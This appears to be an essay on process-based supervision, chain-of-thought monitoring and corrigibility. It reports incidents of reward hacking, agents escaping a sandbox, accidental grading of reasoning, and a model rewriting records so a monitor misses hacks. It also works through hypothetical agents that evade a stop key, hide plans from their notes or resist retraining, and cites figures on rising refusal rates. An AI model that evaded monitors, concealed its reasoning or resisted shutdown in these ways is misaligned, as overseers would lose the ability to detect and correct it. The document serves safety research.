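Smaller steps give a grader less to examine at once. In *ScalePRM*, the PRM struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. However, the padding experiment shows that it is dangerous to let the model decide where steps begin and end when their number affects its reward. Designers would do better to fix the boundaries themselves, for example at each command. This makes it somewhat harder to judge how commands fit together, and a series of commands can do harm even if each one looks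 routine.

A stronger overseer makes fewer errors for training to exploit. To produce training labels for their PRM, Rahman and colleagues had a larger model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The majority votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting takes 16 times as much checking, and it mainly removes random errors. If the checker consistently misses a certain kind of error, all 16 checks will miss it.

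Other methods help the overseer look in the right places:

- *OPD Before RL* tested a stricter judge on answers that claimed to be correct. The judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion, and the researchers removed credit if the quotation was missing or was merely a heading.
- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits in a reward model and another to detect them. The detector then suppresses the reward for answers that look like exploits.
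- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a grading checklist before training starts. It also describes a method that hides some of the criteria at random in each training step, so that the model never trains on the same checklist twice.

These methods make gaming harder and still base approval on the overseer's forecast, but their coverage is limited. A detector trained on the exploits one model found may miss those a more capable model finds later, and a judge that requires quotations can still accept a misleading one.

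### Repairs that bring results back

Researchers in mathematics and coding usually prefer to limit the grader's influence with a check on the final result. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it seriously weakens the safety argument, because the reward for a step then depends again on what happened later.

VeriGate uses the PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it trains on the results alone, exactly as ordinary GRPO does. The agent in the command-log example succeeds in 60% of attempts with the log on and 90% with it off, or 63% overall, since it switches the log off only a tenth of the time. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all fail is

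0.37⁸ ≈ 0.00035,

or about one in 2,800. The overseer's objection to switching off the log would almost never affect training, and the agent would learn to switch it off much as it would under ordinary outcome rewards.

The gate opens far more often on very hard problems. Before training, the small model in *VeriGate* failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in one dataset and 83% in a harder one. When the gate is open, the PRM controls what the model learns, although its scores matched correctness least well on the harder datasets. Even then, VeriGate does not follow the strict rule, because it adds the scores of all later steps to the credit for the current one. Removing the later scores lowered the small model's accuracy on one benchmark from 41.6% to 38.4%.

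Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate doesn't reward some kinds of gaming. If every attempt at a problem shares a habit that raises all the summed scores by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same factor, the model gains nothing from it, because the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. But a new trick normally starts in a few attempts, which then score above average, so training can still spread it.

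Wang, Wang and colleagues made a different concession. They give no process reward when the model's final choice is wrong, and otherwise add the process reward to a reward of 1 for the correct choice. Applied to the log, with the overseer's grades at full weight, the expected rewards would be

log on: 0.6 × (1 + 0.7) = 1.02

log off: 0.9 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.35.

Training would favour switching the log off despite its lower grade, because success now determines whether the grade counts at all.

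*Lean4AgenticRL* gives results even more weight. Success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and the stage reward can add or subtract at most 0.5 after a success or 0.2 after a failure. Leaving aside the penalties for individual commands, a badly graded stage in a successful attempt earns 0.5, while a well-graded stage in a failed attempt earns −0.8. This keeps an agent from doing well just by performing checks for show, but it also means that an overseer's low grade for a dangerous step cannot outweigh the reward for success. When some but fewer than three quarters of the attempts in a group succeed, the method ignores the stage grades and the penalties.

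Knowing the correct answer can also distort a grader's judgment of the steps. When Rahman and colleagues gave their checking model the correct answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that reached wrong answers. The PRM trained on these labels was slightly worse at finding errors than the one trained on majority votes made without the answer.

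Developers may be able to compromise by using the truth about an attempt only to catch misconduct. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, outlines a grader that learns to tell hacking from honest work while another model tries to trick it. The grader needs accurate labels for which attempts were hacks. These labels need not reward success, so they would not necessarily teach an agent to evade oversight. But, as with Heath's learned overseer, developers would have no labels for hacks that nobody can recognise.

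### Seeing the two failures

Gaming within one step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over several. A person reading the output would soon notice an unrelated problem at the end of a solution, or the same critique repeated five times. But the monitor in the loan experiment found almost nothing wrong, because the harm came from how the agent used its summaries in the next step. An overseer who can examine each step properly is therefore better off when single-step gaming replaces multi-step gaming.

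Step-level grading helps less as steps get longer. If an auditor sees only the proposal at the end of five hours of work, a break-in during those hours may be harder to detect than a two-step trick with a summary. An auditor can also misjudge short steps when judging them takes knowledge the auditor lacks, such as whether the system is really as unsure about a legal limit as it claims.

The known cases also come from settings where researchers could check the grader against something more reliable. In *ScalePRM*, the PRM's scores looked perfect while the model was failing, and researchers could see the failure on test problems because they already knew the answers. Developers can run such tests without breaking the strict rule, as long as the results never enter the reward. But if they try many graders and keep only those whose models succeed, the results start to influence training through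 the developers' choices, and they could end up keeping a grader that overlooks misconduct because that misconduct helps the model succeed.

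## Should a model's private reasoning be graded?

An overseer who wants to judge every step has a reason to grade the chain of thought too, and research on process reward models in mathematics routinely does so. OpenAI published some of the best-known research of this kind, but it aims not to grade the private reasoning of its most capable models. It wants monitors to be able to read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, and rewarding a model for acceptable reasoning may teach it only to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

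Suppose the tax-repair agent writes in its notes that running in the background would keep the maintainer from stopping it. A grader could deduct points for the remark. After enough training, the agent might drop the plan, or it might just stop writing about it, and a maintainer who reads the notes could not tell which had happened.

### What monitors gain from ungraded reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Across 24 test environments, monitors given the chain of thought nearly always substantially outperformed those given only actions and final outputs. OpenAI attributes this to ordinary reinforcement learning, which never penalises a model for what it writes while thinking and favours thoughts that help it reach a well-rewarded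 answer, so the text is both candid and useful to the model.

OpenAI now relies on monitoring its models' reasoning during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that reviewer models read the reasoning and tool use in all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, while probes monitor the models' internal activity. When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 break-in, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. But when a model in training reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. It is unclear how much the reasoning contributed to these results, compared with the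 probes and the record of actions.

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought (Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026). Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison covered. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

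The main evidence against grading comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Strong training against a monitor of the model's reasoning did not stop the misbehaviour and made it less visible. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. If the raw text is unfit for users to see, a separate model can summarise or clean it up. A few months later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories called monitorability fragile in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

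### When two rewards conflict

Not every reward for reasoning has this effect. A useful framework splits the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the reasoning text.

The output is whatever the model produces after thinking, such as an answer, a proposed step or a command. The output reward strengthens any thinking that leads to good outputs, however the model words that thinking. The second part of the reward depends only on the wording. The framework assumes that a reasoning model initially tends to write down the important steps of its thinking. The question is then whether a text that earns a high grade can still describe the thinking that earns the output reward.

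The two parts agree if writing a well-graded text makes the model do better work. For example, an accurate grader might give points for identifying the right tax rule, and an agent that works out the rule correctly is more likely to write a correct repair. The parts are independent if the grade concerns something like writing the notes in capital letters, since the agent can still reveal any plan in capitals. They conflict if the output reward favours a plan that the reasoning grader penalises, because no text can then both describe the plan honestly and earn full marks.

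Researchers have tested these predictions by training models on two tasks, one about planting flaws in code and the other about tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they agreed or were independent. Models also learned less easily from conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

The grading of mathematical steps normally falls under agreement, unless the model has learned to exploit the PRM.

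Outcome rewards can favour plans that nobody wanted, which makes a conflict likely. In the tax repair example, a background launch always passes the tests, while a normal launch passes 75% of the time. Suppose a second grader deducts 0.5 whenever the notes mention avoiding the stop key.

| What the agent does | Average reward for the tests | Reward for the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal launch, candid notes | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
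| Background launch, candid notes | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Background launch, notes that leave out the reason | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the deduction, an agent that evades the stop key and says so in its reasoning gets less reward than one that works honestly. But an agent that evades the key without mentioning it still gets the most reward, and would even if the deduction were ten times as large. The outcome reward gives the agent a reason to evade the key, and the reasoning reward gives it a reason not to mention this. The loan experiment had the same structure, with a graded summary in place of private reasoning.

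How easily an agent could learn the behavior in the third row depends on how much thinking the evasion takes. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that a model can do only limited reasoning about a topic it leaves out of its written reasoning. If so, long, complicated plans would be hard to carry out without mentioning them there. Launching a test suite in the background takes almost no planning, so this limit would offer little protection against it.

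### If outcome rewards are removed

Under strict process-based supervision, the earlier grades of 0.8 for a normal launch and 0.6 for a background launch replace the test results. The three totals become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. The normal launch now earns the most, so the agent has nothing to gain from evasion and no reason to conceal it. Grading the notes does no obvious harm here, but it adds little.

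The risk returns if the overseer makes a mistake. If it overlooks the stop key and gives the background launch 0.9, the totals are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, and silent evasion again scores highest. A conflict arises whenever two graders disagree about the same behaviour, even if neither uses results. For example, if an auditor rewards an oversold proposal while a second grader marks down notes that admit to overselling, training favours an agent that oversells without admitting it.

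Removing outcome rewards therefore reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. How much it helps depends on how often the overseer approves something the reasoning grader would penalise. Developers could avoid such disagreements by having one overseer judge the proposal and the reasoning together, but that overseer might approve a bad proposal because the reasoning made it sound sensible.

Anthropic has applied part of this logic. After Claude Mythos Preview behaved badly in early internal use, the company added training environments that tempt the model to exceed its permissions or take destructive shortcuts, and penalise it if it does. Anthropic left out any reward for completing the task, so that a covert violation that escaped the penalty would score no higher than honest restraint. These environments were only part of the model's training, and reward hacking still occurred elsewhere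 in it.

A developer could instead reward only the reasoning. That reward couldn't conflict with an output reward, but nothing would connect the reasoning to the agent's actions. An agent could earn full marks for resolving to respect the stop key, then launch the tests in the background anyway.

### The accidents of 2026

Even developers who intend not to grade a model's reasoning have done so by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

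Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. In one reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems as well as before, so it was apparently not hiding useful information in its choice of words. The test doesn't rule out that the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

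Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at the company. Redwood's main concern is that a developer that cannot reliably carry out its own training plan will misjudge the safety of more powerful models. It thinks that an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward functions would probably have caught the error. If 8% of the inputs were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be

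0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 4,000. Redwood also suggests an automatic check, in which developers change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Redwood adds that Anthropic does not rest its safety case mainly on readable reasoning, so these lapses may not be typical of how it handles measures it depends on more.

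Anthropic later found more leaks and acknowledged that it had previously believed almost all of them were gone. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated the share of exposed episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than in April because it counts only exposed episodes that the company went on to train on. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, although it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Webull reports that Anthropic aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls. An audit of 100 samples would usually miss leaks that rare, so Anthropic will need automatic checks.

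OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to detect graded reasoning and ran it on past training. During the training of several GPT-5 series models, language models that scored the attempts could see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

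OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose, and the properties it examined did not change much. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

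Redwood mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining doubts are about rare but important remarks. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those attempts. That would be 15 attempts in a million overall. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The effect would be too small to show up in the graders' average scores or in a general measure of monitorability, but a very large training run might contain enough of these cases to teach the model to stop making the remark.

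Redwood's reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had led the models to suppress mentions of misaligned aims or other worrying things. Even if it had, a monitor reading the reasoning would probably still notice an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would mainly lose the early evidence of misaligned aims that they would need to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Grading proposals and actions only

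A developer can keep both aims by grading what an agent proposes and does, but not its private reasoning. As in Karnofsky's protocol, the overseer would judge the proposed command and any explanation the agent wrote for it, but would not read the chain of thought. A separate monitor would read the chain of thought and report to people, but its findings would not affect the reward.

The separation has to be strict, because an overseer who reads the reasoning while grading a command is in effect grading both. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in much the same way. Strict separation also means the overseer has less information. If the agent's notes show that a harmless-looking command will disable the stop key, the overseer, who hasn't seen the notes, may approve the command even as the monitor flags it.

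When a monitor raises such an alarm, some responses put less pressure on the model's reasoning than others. Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors, but it uses their findings to repair faulty rewards and environments. It does not use the monitors while developing the repair, so they can still serve as an independent test. A small experiment suggests that monitors are easier to evade when a model can revise repeatedly using their feedback. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that a monitor would be less likely to flag them. After a single attempt, the monitor still detected every tested hack often enough to count it as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard for a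 monitor that it never trains against, but a monitor whose verdict fed into the reward would face conditions closer to it.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases a monitor caught by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. This score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. Training on varied tasks and on tasks that require following detailed instructions helped most.

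Larger models give more cause for concern. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its own reasoning text in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers this control undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it for a monitor. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control, and that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. They expect models to get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

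Grading proposals can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do mainly because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and output, so training on one changes the other. If he is right, the accidental grading was a smaller problem than this indirect effect. An agent that learns to write respectable proposals may start to write respectable notes too, even though nobody grades the notes.

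This arrangement leaves the agent's reasons for its actions unsupervised. In the tax repair, the overseer would mark the agent down for launching the tests in the background, without seeing its notes. If the notes contained a plan to avoid the maintainer, the monitor could alert someone to halt the run, but the agent's grade would stay the same. An agent that launched the tests normally only because it thought someone was watching would get the same grade as one that had no objection to being stopped.

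## Is removing the incentive enough to make a model corrigible?

Proponents of process-based supervision might claim that training never rewards an agent for resisting correction, or they might make the stronger claim that the trained agent will not resist. The incentive theorem supports only the weaker claim. A developer could meet all of the theorem's assumptions and still end up with an agent that resists retraining.

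This can happen because training grades what an agent does, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one version of the tax-repair agent wants each step to look sensible to its overseer. Another wants the shop to charge the right tax next year, and has learned that proposing sensible steps achieves this. If both propose the same steps throughout training, they earn the same grades, and training favours neither. Then the maintainer decides to retrain the agent for a different job. The version that cares about next year's tax now has a reason to interfere, although no grade ever rewarded interference.

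A model may also keep unwanted habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model's character might lead it to hack even when MONA gives it no incentive to.

### Why an agent might care about later steps

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's protocol would stop training from reinforcing small evasions of control, but he still worries about goal misgeneralisation.

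Byrnes argues that an agent can better predict an auditor's grades if it also predicts the future, because the auditor considers where each proposed step will lead. The agent's expectations about the future will then correlate to some extent with its grades. He thinks a learning system will probably come to want things that correlate with its reward, so he expects a capable agent to have at least some desires about what happens after its next proposal.

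Training on the next step may not remove such desires. Byrnes grants that it would discourage an agent from giving up part of its current grade for a later one, but the agent normally faces no such choice. An agent that wants the repair to succeed proposes good steps, and the good grades it receives strengthen the desire along with the behaviour. Acting on the desire would earn a bad grade only in unfamiliar situations, such as a first real chance to escape the developers' control. A sufficiently capable agent might succeed at the first attempt, and then a bad grade would come too late.

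Byrnes thinks long periods of unsupervised thinking make this worse. An agent that brainstorms for an hour before each proposal does better if it can set itself subgoals, invent its own strategies and notice what it is confused about. It would need the same skills to turn a proposal into the first move in a plan against its overseers. It would have practised them only inside its sealed environment, but Byrnes doesn't see this as much of a barrier. He points out that if our universe were a simulation, nothing would ever have rewarded people for acting outside it, yet some people think about how one might influence the world beyond. Allowing only a little thinking before each proposal would remove his worry, though he doubts such an agent could get much done.

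Karnofsky agrees that this could happen, but in a comment that Byrnes quotes, he calls it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes. He gives significant weight to a future in which process-based supervision is enough even though researchers never learn to train a model's internal motives directly.

The reason Karnofsky suggests is that misgeneralisation is most dangerous when a model can learn a proxy for the intended aim, and such proxies may do less harm under process-based supervision. That seems plausible. If reward depends only on passing tests, an aim like "finish, whatever is in the way" is consistent with every reward the agent receives. It is less consistent with the grades of an overseer who sometimes objects to how the agent finishes. Byrnes grants that Karnofsky may be right, but replies that this would make outcome-based rewards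 even worse without making process-based supervision safe.

The two sides disagree less about one kind of system. If a model learned almost everything by imitating human text, with a tiny amount of reinforcement learning on top, Byrnes would mostly expect it to plan as people typically do, and people don't typically plan coups against humanity. He credits the imitation for this, and thinks that rewarding hours of unreadable brainstorming would work against it. He also warns that his argument assumes future systems that learn more like a brain than like a language model. Today's agents fit neither picture well, since they start from human text and then go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Measuring how much of their planning comes from each source would do much to settle who is right, but neither side has done so.

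### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. He argued that an agent trained only on its next reward may still think beyond its next step. If the overseer's grades depend on long-term consequences, an agent that works out those consequences will choose steps that get better grades.

He supported this with a short piece of algebra. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s, let s′ be the state that follows, and let γ be the discount factor. An ordinary far-sighted agent would make the same choices as the myopic one if its reward were

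R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′).

In the command-log example, the sceptical overseer gives 0.7 to leaving the log on and 0.5 to switching it off. Suppose the best step available next, which is also the last, would earn approval of 0.6 with the log on and 0.9 with it off, and γ is 1. The converted rewards for the choice about the log are

log on: 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

log off: 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.

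A far-sighted agent adds the later approval back and gets 0.7 and 0.5 again, so it also leaves the log on. Both agents would benefit from the same kind of thinking, and Ngo concluded that a short horizon does nothing by itself to prevent dangerous long-term plans.

Shah agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic thinking, and didn't consider such thinking one of its major benefits. But the converted reward still contains the overseer's opinion of every step, so the equivalence doesn't count against relying on that opinion. Shah argued that small errors in a reward for outcomes can end up rewarding catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

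Ngo doubted that approval would stay harmless once it was good enough to train a capable agent. For example, an overseer who approves of whatever helps an agent collect more berries will approve of the agent gaining power, because power helps. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove. Ngo replied that an overseer who could notice this could also punish it when training with ordinary rewards.

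In the loan experiment, both agents had the same monitor, but only the ordinary agent learned to get round it. So a short horizon can have a safety benefit that Ngo had not been able to identify. The experiment doesn't contradict his algebra, because it changed the horizon while keeping the grades fixed, and it doesn't show either agent's reasoning.

Ngo also expected that an agent would hardly ever stumble on a way to tamper with its own training. An agent that did tamper would already have intended to, so developers would need to prevent the intention instead of withholding the reward. Later evidence weakens this part of the argument. The agents that earned reward for break-ins during OpenAI's training didn't rewrite the training code, but they show that training can reinforce such behaviour long before an agent has any settled plan against its developers. Ngo's point about preventing intentions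 still holds for an agent that acquires them in some other way.

### Approval as a reason to defer

Christiano's work gives approval a more positive role, because an overseer can approve of deference itself. His approval-directed agents do whatever their overseer would rate most highly. An overseer who wants to stay in control will rate halting highly when somebody presses the stop key, so the agent halts. The designers don't have to balance a reward for stopping against the value of carrying on, as they would in the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues studied. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes the same hope for honesty. Such agents would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors would not want them to, though the essay adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

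An overseer can teach deference in this way only if the occasion arises in training. Suppose someone regularly interrupts the tax-repair agent, which ignores the stop key in 10% of cases. If the overseer gives 0.9 to halting and 0.2 to carrying on, the push towards carrying on is

0.1 × 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.063,

so training makes resistance rarer. If nobody ever presses the key, the push is zero, and the agent's response to its first interruption depends on whatever it has picked up elsewhere.

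Christiano expects this kind of corrigibility to tolerate mistakes. An agent doesn't need to understand people very accurately to predict that they want a machine to stop when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to mislead them. He thinks it is easier to recognise that a plan would deceive someone than to devise a good deception, so a more capable agent should overlook deception less often. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would want the error corrected. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin, in which an agent that starts close enough to being corrigible will help its overseers make it more so.

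He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it currently serves the agent's long-term values. If those values differed even slightly from the overseer's, the two could become adversaries and the agent would lose its reason to defer. The version of the tax-repair agent that cares about next year's tax is fragile in this way.

The argument describes an agent that is trying to do what its overseer wants. It doesn't show that training will produce one, and Christiano acknowledges that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures of learning. To address those failures, he looks to adversarial training, which searches for situations where a model misbehaves and trains it on them. This could expose an agent that mishandles an unusual kind of interruption, but it would have more trouble exposing one that can tell a staged opportunity to misbehave from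 a real one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares and others, thinks the prediction of approval could itself go wrong. According to Christiano's account of the objection in a comment on Arbital, a system that learns to predict people might predict that they approve of actions that maximise expected utility, for some notion of utility that it has worked out for itself. It might then end up killing its users while still predicting that they would approve. Christiano's best answer is that researchers will see in advance whether systems predict such simple preferences well, and that more capable successors should predict them at least as well. Yudkowsky worries that a principle that looks harmless in a weak system may have extreme implications in a strong one, which tests on weak systems can't rule out.

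### When the overseer is wrong

Approval can teach deference only as well as the overseer judges it. The table continues the example of the interrupted agent, with invented grades.

| The overseer | Grade for halting | Grade for carrying on | Push towards carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is wrong about tax law but wants the agent to stop when told | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.063 |
| Pays little attention and grades both alike | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
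| Believes the agent's claim that stopping would corrupt orders | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.027 |

The error about tax law leads to a bad repair, but the agent still learns to stop, so the maintainer can have the repair redone. Christiano's argument is strongest here, because deference lets people fix mistakes about everything else. His claim that approval fails gracefully also fits the inattentive overseer fairly well. He expects an apathetic overseer to produce a half-hearted agent, not a malicious one. But such an overseer teaches the agent nothing about stopping, so any resistance it already shows will persist.

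In the last row, the overseer's approval causes the resistance. The agent's claim will sometimes be true, because stopping a program halfway through a database update can do damage. But if the overseer approves of resistance whenever the claim is true, the agent learns that a good enough reason justifies ignoring the stop key, and it can then come up with reasons of its own. It would be safer to give the highest grade to pausing, reporting the danger and leaving the decision to the maintainer. Then the agent gains nothing by exaggerating the danger, unless the maintainer believes it too.

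An agent can mislead its supervisor without addressing them. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge whether the opening paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is good enough, it includes the propaganda, which sways the supervisor to grade the opening slightly higher. A vaguer prediction would protect the supervisor, but Ngo thought it would also prevent them from rewarding plans that depend on detail, such as making the particular bolts that a rocket will need months later.

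Mistakes about who should be in charge are worse than mistakes about any one step. An approval-directed agent will help replace its overseer if the current overseer approves, which is useful when people want to appoint a better one. But if the agent persuaded its overseer just once to hand the grading to a more lenient model, every later grade would change. Christiano's basin of attraction would not correct this, because the agent would be deferring faithfully to the wrong overseer.

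### Training on corrigible behaviour directly

A developer who wants a corrigible model could also reward corrigible behaviour wherever they can stage it, regardless of how the rest of training works. The largest published test of this is OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote artificial but realistic conversations about fifteen "beneficial traits" in twelve fields, from medicine to engineering. One trait was corrigibility, which they defined as remaining steerable, asking what people intend, accepting correction or shutdown, preserving oversight, and avoiding manipulation. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply.

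They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other on a mixture in which these conversations replaced 5% of that data. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score for seven of the traits was 0.406 for the first model and 0.607 for the second. The corrigibility score was 0.264 for the first model, the lowest of the seven, and 0.468 for the second, where it was nearly tied for lowest.

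The results on 53 separately designed evaluations matter more than the improvement on similar conversations, which was expected. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the 53, and its average gain across the whole set was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests, but its average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points.

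Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose trait conversations were all about health. It did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model was trained on the full set of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved seven. The change therefore came from what the graders approved of, not from the subject matter. This is encouraging for Christiano's idea that an overseer can teach deference by approving of it.

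Part of the improvement is that the model refuses more often, with a refusal rate of 23.9% on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. Refusals don't explain the gain in corrigibility, which was just as large in conversations where neither model refused. But they matter in the tests most relevant to hidden aims, which check for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that developers don't want. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, yet where neither model refused, their scores were almost identical, at 0.549 and 0.551. Declining a tempting task may be the right response, but it is weaker evidence of a changed disposition than doing the task honestly.

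How well such training carries over to new situations may depend on whether a model learns reasons or only examples. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task, cut its own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents that explained why an AI should behave well also helped more than demonstrations alone, and as Jagadeesh and colleagues note, some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. An overseer who only marks halting when the stop key is pressed as correct may therefore teach a narrower lesson than one who also trains the agent on explanations of why people need to be able to stop it.

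Neither study tests process-based supervision in the strict sense. OpenAI's study used its criteria to grade replies without waiting for their consequences, much as approval does, but the other 95% of the data was ordinary reinforcement learning in both models, so the comparison can't show whether removing outcome rewards would have added anything. The corrigibility score also comes from conversations, where a model may agree to be shut down without having a task to finish or access to a stop key.

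OpenAI's tests of how well the traits last have mixed implications for corrigibility. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning lost 0.46 points on a set of general alignment questions, while the trait-trained model lost only 0.07. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the traits, since a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change. Resistance to harmful fine-tuning is useful against an attacker, but a corrigible model also has to accept retraining by its legitimate developers when the new aim conflicts with its existing values. The trait-trained model did respond as readily as the ordinary one to a prompt that asked for careful medical advice, so it had not become resistant to direction in general. The researchers did not try to retrain it towards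 something harmless that its new traits would oppose.

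## How much capability does it cost?

Process-based supervision may make a system less capable, and that loss is part of the alignment tax. Its size depends on which version the developer adopts. Step-level grading can make a model better because it adds information to training, but the strict rule removes information about how the agent's earlier steps turned out.

### Grading steps in mathematics

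Uesato and colleagues counted wrong answers and faulty reasoning separately. A solution had faulty reasoning if it reached the right answer but contained at least one wrong step. One model, for instance, correctly found that someone who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

The process-based model learned by imitating solutions people wrote, while the outcome-based model learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. At test time, each model made 96 attempts at every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

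| How the model learned | What chose among its attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Its own attempts with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
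| Imitation, then single steps that a PRM preferred | The PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
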